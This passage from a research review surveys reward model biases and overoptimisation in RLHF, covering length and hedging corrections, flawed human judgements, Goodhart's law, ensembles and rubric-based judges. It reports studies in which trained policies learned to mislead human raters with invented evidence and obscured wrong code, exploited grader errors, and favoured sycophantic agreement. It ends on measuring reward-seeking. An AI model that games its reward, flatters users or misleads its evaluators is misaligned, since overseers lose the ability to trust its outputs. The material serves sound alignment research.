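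The correction worked best on hedging, where it cut the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to about zero. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured a direct correct answer over a hedged one about 99% of the time on MMLU questions, whether or not it could answer them. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it couldn't. The correction also greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias related to the order of options, but it helped the newer models less consistently. Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on maths questions shrank only from 24 points to 19.

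Removing a single direction failed on agreement with the user, because that direction also carried useful information. On one set of questions, the removal cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut acceptance of correct suggestions from 57% to 17%. The researchers expected a single direction to be inadequate for style too.

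Correcting for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction for stated confidence could do more harm. At full strength, it lowered from 0.35 to 0.13 the correlation between Skywork-Llama-8B's preferred confidence level and whether its answer was right, though at half strength it left the correlation unchanged.

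Fein and colleagues also used the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers. On maths problems, the average share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four reward models averaged 69.4% before and after. On open-ended prompts, an automatic judge that adjusts for length favoured the corrected choices for four reward models and the original choices for AllenAI-Llama-8B. No human raters compared the outputs. The correction changes how reward models score text, but there is little evidence so far that it improves the text a good reward model selects.

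Correction at scoring time can also target features that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers for this purpose.

### Adjusting for length

Length-controlled comparison corrects for length in the evaluation and leaves the reward model unchanged. The length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark adjusts win rates for length, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries, so verbosity improves a model's ranking less. The adjustment may also remove credit for detail that readers wanted, and the reward model's bias still affects training and selection. Fein and colleagues add that the adjustment is based on all prompts together, so it may be wrong for any one prompt.

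The same weakness affected a method by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), which estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. When Fein and colleagues tried it on AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all outputs. But it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt, the correlation that matters for best-of-n. On maths problems, the method reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's share of correct selections from 71.5% to 67.9%.

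### Changing the training pairs

Another remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until the longer and shorter outputs win equally often at each difference in length. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, it removed the positive correlation between score and length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Some loss is expected because length had helped predict people's choices. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, yet automatic judges preferred the resulting policy's much shorter answers 57% of the time. On the conversation data, balancing hardly reduced the correlation.

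Adding training pairs that ranked a real answer above an answer to a different question worked better. This cut the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, perhaps because the model had to use content to rank these pairs. The policies trained with this reward still wrote longer outputs than the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or a list, which removed 57% of their data. The reward model became almost neutral about both features, but its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71% to 64%. They had more success training two scores at once, one for quality and one for formatting, with a penalty if the quality score tracked the amount of formatting. The resulting model was nearly as neutral, and its accuracy on the same comparisons was 73%. This method works only for features that developers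 have identified and can count.

Counterfactual pairs target a bias more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which they labelled the version with exaggerated jargon, padding or another feature as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and overall accuracy on the first RewardBench held steady. Always labelling the exaggerated version as worse could teach a model to penalise features that readers sometimes want.

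### Searching for the scorer's own mistakes

All these remedies require someone to name the bias first. REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, instead uses the reward model to find its own errors:

1. A policy trained to write good responses proposes likely next tokens.
2. The software picks tokens that lower the reward score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good response with an undeservedly low score.
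3. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad responses, and the software steers these towards high scores.
4. The researchers keep the responses that reverse the original ranking, label them correctly and retrain the reward model.

They applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which increased the data by about 10%. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when test responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings, though they did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unchanged responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each data set had 512 test pairs, so those drops could be due to chance.

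REFORM finds examples of mistakes but doesn't explain them, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that it protects against every paraphrase. Its labels also depend on the two policies reliably producing good and bad responses, which was checked by language models but not by people.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each version four times. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change.

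Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The outputs probably became more confident because cutting hedges shortens them and raises their reward score. The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the wrong answers, since shortening may have damaged accuracy in some other way.

A penalty on length might also favour replies that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter on average.

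The researchers proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of outputs can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the true quality of every output is known, because a correction's effect also depends on the policy that the corrected reward model will select from or train. They recommend using the corrected model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measuring quality, length, confidence and agreement in the new outputs. They also reviewed 30 published studies of bias remedies. Twelve reported better outputs after selection or training and no setting in which quality fell, but none of the 30 measured enough other features to rule out a new bias.

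## When are the human judgements themselves wrong?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for biases in reward models by comparing the models' scores with human choices. This method works only where people choose well. Suppose a question has a correct answer and a fluent but false one, and hurried raters pick the false one 70% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the false answer higher. It agrees with the majority and is perfectly calibrated to the raters' choices, so checking agreement and calibration would not reveal the problem. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only measure the 70% more precisely.

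To find mistakes in human judgements, researchers need something more reliable to compare them with. Some have used judgements by professionals, and others have used questions with known answers.

### Professional translators and other raters

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-rate entries from the 2020 WMT competition. For each of two language pairs, six professionals marked errors under MQM in ten sets of translations, some of them by human translators. Different professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The table counts how many pairs of systems each of these two groups ranked in the same order as the professionals who marked errors, based on the published averages. Human translators are counted as systems.

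| Raters | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, simple scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, simple scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| WMT's original ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

For Chinese–English, WMT's original ratings agreed with the professionals no more often than chance. The professionals' simple ratings ranked systems almost as well as error marking did, so expertise seems to have mattered more than the method. But three professionals rated each segment, compared with one crowd worker, which probably explains some of the gap. WMT had fewer than one usable rating per segment on average. Its English–German raters were researchers and translators, so crowd workers didn't cause the poor result there.

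One of the English–German translations was a paraphrase by linguists, who deliberately changed the wording and sentence structure as much as possible. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

The weaker ratings were also misleading about the quality of automatic metrics. When metrics ranked the English–German machine translations, their average Kendall's τ was 0.44 with WMT's ratings and 0.64 with the professionals', so they were better at this than they had seemed. Once human translations were included, the average was 0.39 with WMT's ratings but only 0.12 with the professionals'. The metrics underrated human translations, and WMT's raters had often done the same, so comparing the metrics with WMT's ratings hid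 much of the problem. These figures are rough because there were only seven machine systems.

### Agreement between raters

Raters can agree and still be wrong, or disagree despite rating carefully. In the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues had all the annotators for a language pair rate one shared set of translations. The average correlation between two annotators ranged from 0.17 for English into Maasai to 0.96 for English into Egyptian Arabic.

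English into Chinese had a correlation of only 0.23, although its 39 annotators were experienced translators or linguists. A likely reason is that the systems were much closer in quality, with average scores of 70 to 89 out of 100, compared with 1 to 79 for Egyptian Arabic. For Maasai, the annotators gave even the professional human translation an average of only 9.6. Either that translation was very bad or the ratings are a poor measure of quality.

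Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet, and the task asked for Cyrillic. A translation researcher who examined the Serbian ratings found that annotators seemed to have marked every word of some translations as an error just because it was in Latin script. They gave these translations scores ranging from 10 to 90. Elsewhere they failed to mark nonexistent words as errors and marked correct passages as wrong.

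The researcher then re-rated 40 documents from nine systems. Gemini still ranked first, and one of the systems penalised for its script still ranked last. But UvA-MT, which had also been penalised for its script, now scored about the same as Claude, which had beaten it by 14 points in the official results. One person's ratings of 40 documents can't establish the correct ranking, but they suggest that the official scores partly measured which script a system used.

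### What an overall rating misses

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate 900 model outputs from 1 to 5 and another group to check the same outputs for ten kinds of error. They then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller effects, so a reward model trained on the overall ratings would penalise them only lightly.

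Asking raters about each error separately didn't fully solve this. The researchers included some outputs that answered a different prompt and told raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked these outputs as less factual, perhaps because they had formed a poor overall impression and looked for errors to match.

Confident wording had a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks aren't an unbiased standard, but the result suggests that reward models may have learned from people to penalise hedging.

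### Answers that agree with the user

People may also favour replies that tell them they are right, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggested. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of people's choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

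The researchers then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select replies and to train a model. As they optimised harder against the reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n selection gave more truthful replies when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model read. People and reward models usually preferred a reply that corrected a user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it, but not always.

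This regression didn't separate justified agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated them by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then grade how strongly each reply agreed with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less. Community Alignment is a data set from annotators in five countries, and Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website.

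| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which the 2023 study also used, people favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or personal claim was invalid. Some of the preference for agreement found earlier was therefore probably justified. Chatbot Arena's users showed the reverse pattern, so the problem depends on who is choosing and what they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement could teach a reward model to reward agreement in general, and the model might then reward agreement with false claims.

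### Training that misled raters

If raters have predictable weaknesses, a policy trained on their judgements may learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a second 7B model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for the problem (34 on average).

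For the passage questions, the team trained one policy against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and a second policy against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the raters, who had mostly written a few simple tests in a pilot study. The reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, while two raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

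The team then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

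| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely increased. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance. Both readers and programmers were still trying, as readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

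After training, the model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

### Was the experiment realistic?

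The time limit made the readers' task very hard, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Professional evaluators may have more time, but Wen and colleagues point out that public voting sites often rely on untrained people who spend about a minute.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so the models could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the policy could raise its reward only by making its answers sound right.

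Training against a general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when the critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also stayed near 50% with the new model and prompts but without the full passage, so the passage accounted for most of the improvement. In that test, however, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the particular model or prompts.

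The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters often lack the time to check a long article, and that training software commonly cuts text short. The published paper doesn't mention either restriction. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three experiments and used no human raters. They found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

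The human ratings are still good evidence that a policy can fool raters when its reward favours persuasion, but much weaker evidence that this happens in well-designed training, where a policy can also earn a higher reward by being right.

### Ways to get better judgements

Hiring experts is the best-supported remedy, at least in translation, but it is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that professionals must rate about 950 segments per system to produce a reliable ranking for English–German, and 3,700 for Chinese–English. Experts also disagree about individual texts. The professionals' simple ratings and their error marking correlated at only about 0.5 on single segments.

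More time should help raters check facts, but none of these studies gave the same raters different time limits. Better ratings also help little if the reward model lacks the information raters relied on. The task-specific reward model in the passage experiment learned from people who had no time limit, and the policy trained with it still misled readers.

Breaking a judgement into checkable questions has had mixed results. Crowd workers asked specifically about factual errors were still swayed by confident wording. Freitag and colleagues think MQM stops raters from penalising a translation just for being less literal, because it requires them to mark specific errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model as a grader, which judges the claim first and then the reply, and it matched the experts' agreed verdict on 92.9% of 99 test cases.

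Models can also write critiques that point out possible errors to a human rater. Wen and colleagues reviewed studies of this and related aids, such as debates between models, and found that most hadn't tested the aids on subtle, misleading errors. An automated assistant may also have biases. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an LLM judge's scores, rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 percentage points more unjustified agreement than rubrics that played them down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause this problem.

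Tasks with verifiable answers can be scored without human raters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of an imitation of human approval, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. The check has to be thorough, because a model rewarded for passing two easy tests had learned to pass easy tests. Summaries, translations and conversations contain facts that a program or a person can verify, but no answer key covers everything a reader values in them.

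### Error and taste

Some disagreements come from differing preferences rather than mistakes, and would remain even if every rater were an expert with unlimited time. No single score per reply can suit every reader in these cases. Suppose half of all readers prefer brief replies 90% of the time and the other half prefer detailed ones 90% of the time. Overall, each kind wins half of the comparisons, so a reward model gives them equal scores, as it would if nobody cared about length. If instead 60% of readers always preferred brief replies and 40% always preferred detailed ones, best-of-n would give everyone the brief reply, which 40% would like less.

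Rating methods can separate disagreements caused by error from those caused by differences in judgement or values. MQM, as Freitag and colleagues applied it, lets a rater mark a purely subjective objection as "neutral", which does not lower the translation's score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims that the evidence refutes separately from those on which experts disagree and those based on faith or values. A rater who accepts a refuted claim has made an error, but two raters who disagree because their values differ may both be right.

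The same text can involve both. In the Serbian re-rating, the researcher also marked passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic while keeping the full meaning. GemTrans, which had finished in the middle of the official ranking, had the most of any system, at 5.7% of its words, and more than the human translator. But the researcher also marked 9.6% of its words as errors, many of them grammatical. Careful readers should be able to agree on the grammar, but they could reasonably differ on how many grammatical errors they would accept for livelier prose.

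## What happens when a reward score is optimised harder?

Picking the best of 1,000 outputs raises the reward score more than picking the best of ten, and longer training usually raises it further. How much of the extra score reflects better text depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

### Errors that behave like noise

In the simplest model, a reward score equals the output's quality plus an independent random error. The highest-scoring outputs then tend to be good outputs with lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with a known score. If quality and error both follow normal distributions and the average error is zero,

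expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Suppose a reward score is the sum of an output's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the amount by which an output's score exceeds the mean then comes from quality, so an output that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. Best-of-16 sampling keeps the highest-scoring of 16 outputs. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the score's standard deviation is 1.41, so the chosen output scores about 2.5 points above average. Its quality is about 1.25 points above average.

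This shortfall is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this form with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height predicts ability imperfectly, so the tallest players are usually worse than their height suggests. The team still gains from choosing taller players. Under the noise model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so that model can't explain why OpenAI's 2020 summaries got worse as their scores kept rising.

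### Rare but enormous errors

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose one output in a million contains a phrase that adds 1,000 points to its score and nothing to its quality. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise stays the same, raises its average score by about 10 points. The KL divergence from the starting policy is only

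0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08

With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty for this is 0.004 points. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward score are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises quality indefinitely.

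El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality. In one of its heavy-tailed examples, expected quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

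Actual reward models look less dangerous in this respect. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, which implies light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the team tested only two reward models.

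### Text unlike the training data

It is more likely that quality falls because optimisation produces text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and they call the milder effect of noise regressional Goodhart. Their classification has two further categories. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it, as when informative answers happen to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure.

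Quality can also fall from the start of optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy score overrates two rare, bad outputs, selection first raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls immediately.

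### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human ratings would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model in place of human raters. They took this "gold" model, which has 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT study and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

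The gold score rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's average gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they proposed using results for up to 1,000 samples, also fit later results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

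Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, so that the gold score is d(1 − 0.25d). The score peaks at d = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero and the KL divergence, d², is 4. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
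| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain, and the gold score returns to zero only at about 24 million samples. Best-of-n overoptimises slowly because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score or to lower it, so the same KL limit can't be used for both methods. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

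Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

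### Later versions of the law

How far to optimise should depend on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for outputs whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds ln M, moving the policy further brings nothing and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise ln M by 2.3, so even a large investment in labels supports only a little more optimisation.

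They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence that the peak grows slowly than that it follows the square root. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

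Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

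### What the stand-in leaves untested

A gold model shows how far a proxy departs from another reward model. If labellers preferred confident mistakes, the gold model would have learned to reward them, and those mistakes would be scored as quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their study. They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If a gold model shares a proxy's errors, its score will rise with the proxy's, and overoptimisation will look milder than it is.

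The gold model's labels are also consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. Human ratings of summaries in 2020 also rose and then fell as optimisation increased, which supports the general shape of the curve. But nobody has shown that the fitted coefficients predict where human ratings would peak.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five models score an output 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. Taking the mean gives 3, which is still raised by the exaggerated score. Taking the minimum gives 2. The third method penalises disagreement between the models by subtracting a multiple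 of the variance from the mean. The variance here is 4, so a multiple of 0.5 gives a score of 1.

A 7B "gold" reward model provided the preference labels in place of people, and in some runs 25% of the labels were reversed to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, there was no overoptimisation when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalising variance. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

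Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using labels from people. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different summary first among the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in later training. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, outputs chosen by ensembles with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles with the same pretraining and 85% for a single reward model.

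All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but training against the ensemble raised the share to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch copied from the post. When training rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The reward models' scores agreed because the models had all learned the same associations and extended them in the same direction on unfamiliar text.

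*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, and the policy approaches the one that is best under the members' average score. Any bias in that average carries over to the policy. Metric ensembles in translation had the same weakness when their members were closely related.

### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

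Another remedy is to collect new preferences as the policy changes, so that its outputs stop being unfamiliar. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up over rounds. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, gives

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

so the gain from retraining is β × d × ln k. With β at 0.25 and d at 10, four rounds add 3.5 points and eight add 5.2. The term with α doesn't change, which means that retraining can't recover the part of the score lost to ordinary noise.

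*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a 7B gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive and the proxy score was much closer to it. But improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

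The choice of reward model training data and the policy's starting point in each round both mattered a lot. Training each reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data or a sample. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the safest option. A policy that carried on from the previous round sometimes never recovered from earlier overoptimisation, because its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much.

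Retraining a reward model may delay overoptimisation only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates restored agreement between an expert reward and a reward model that learned only from numerical scores, but the policy overoptimised the reward model again within 200 training steps in every round.

### Do stronger scorers solve the problem?

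Many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric as the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then slipped, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

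Their remedy is to hide a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Over the last 200 steps on science questions, the 8B model averaged 57% under the stronger judge with half the criteria hidden, compared with 50% without the method. The peak score was almost the same with the method, and the score still fell 16 points from it, so hiding criteria slows the decline but does not prevent it.

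*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found better results with a stronger training judge. It measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger open model. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

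The stronger judge could only apply the criteria in the rubric. Automatic judges using a rubric preferred the trained policy, but those judging overall quality without one preferred the model from before training. After training, the answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. No person compared the two sets of answers, so the result only shows that automatic judges disagreed. It still fits the extremal pattern, because a judge that applies an incomplete rubric more accurately will miss qualities the rubric omits.

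*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that larger judges helped in creative writing too, even when they were bigger than the policy they trained. The researchers measured quality with a 32B judge trained on Reddit votes for stories, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Overoptimisation remained severe in some runs. Training with one 4B judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, raised a policy's rating to a peak of 803, but the rating had dropped to 501 by step 460.

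### Policies that reason about their grader

In all these experiments, a policy could exploit scoring errors without representing them, because training made high-scoring outputs more likely. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-hacking when the actions are unintended. He distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on that. His example of reward-hacking without reward-seeking is a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by deciding not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice.

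When the grader rewards what developers want, it is hard to tell whether a model is seeking reward or trying to do what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and another on invented documents implying that it rewarded honesty. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

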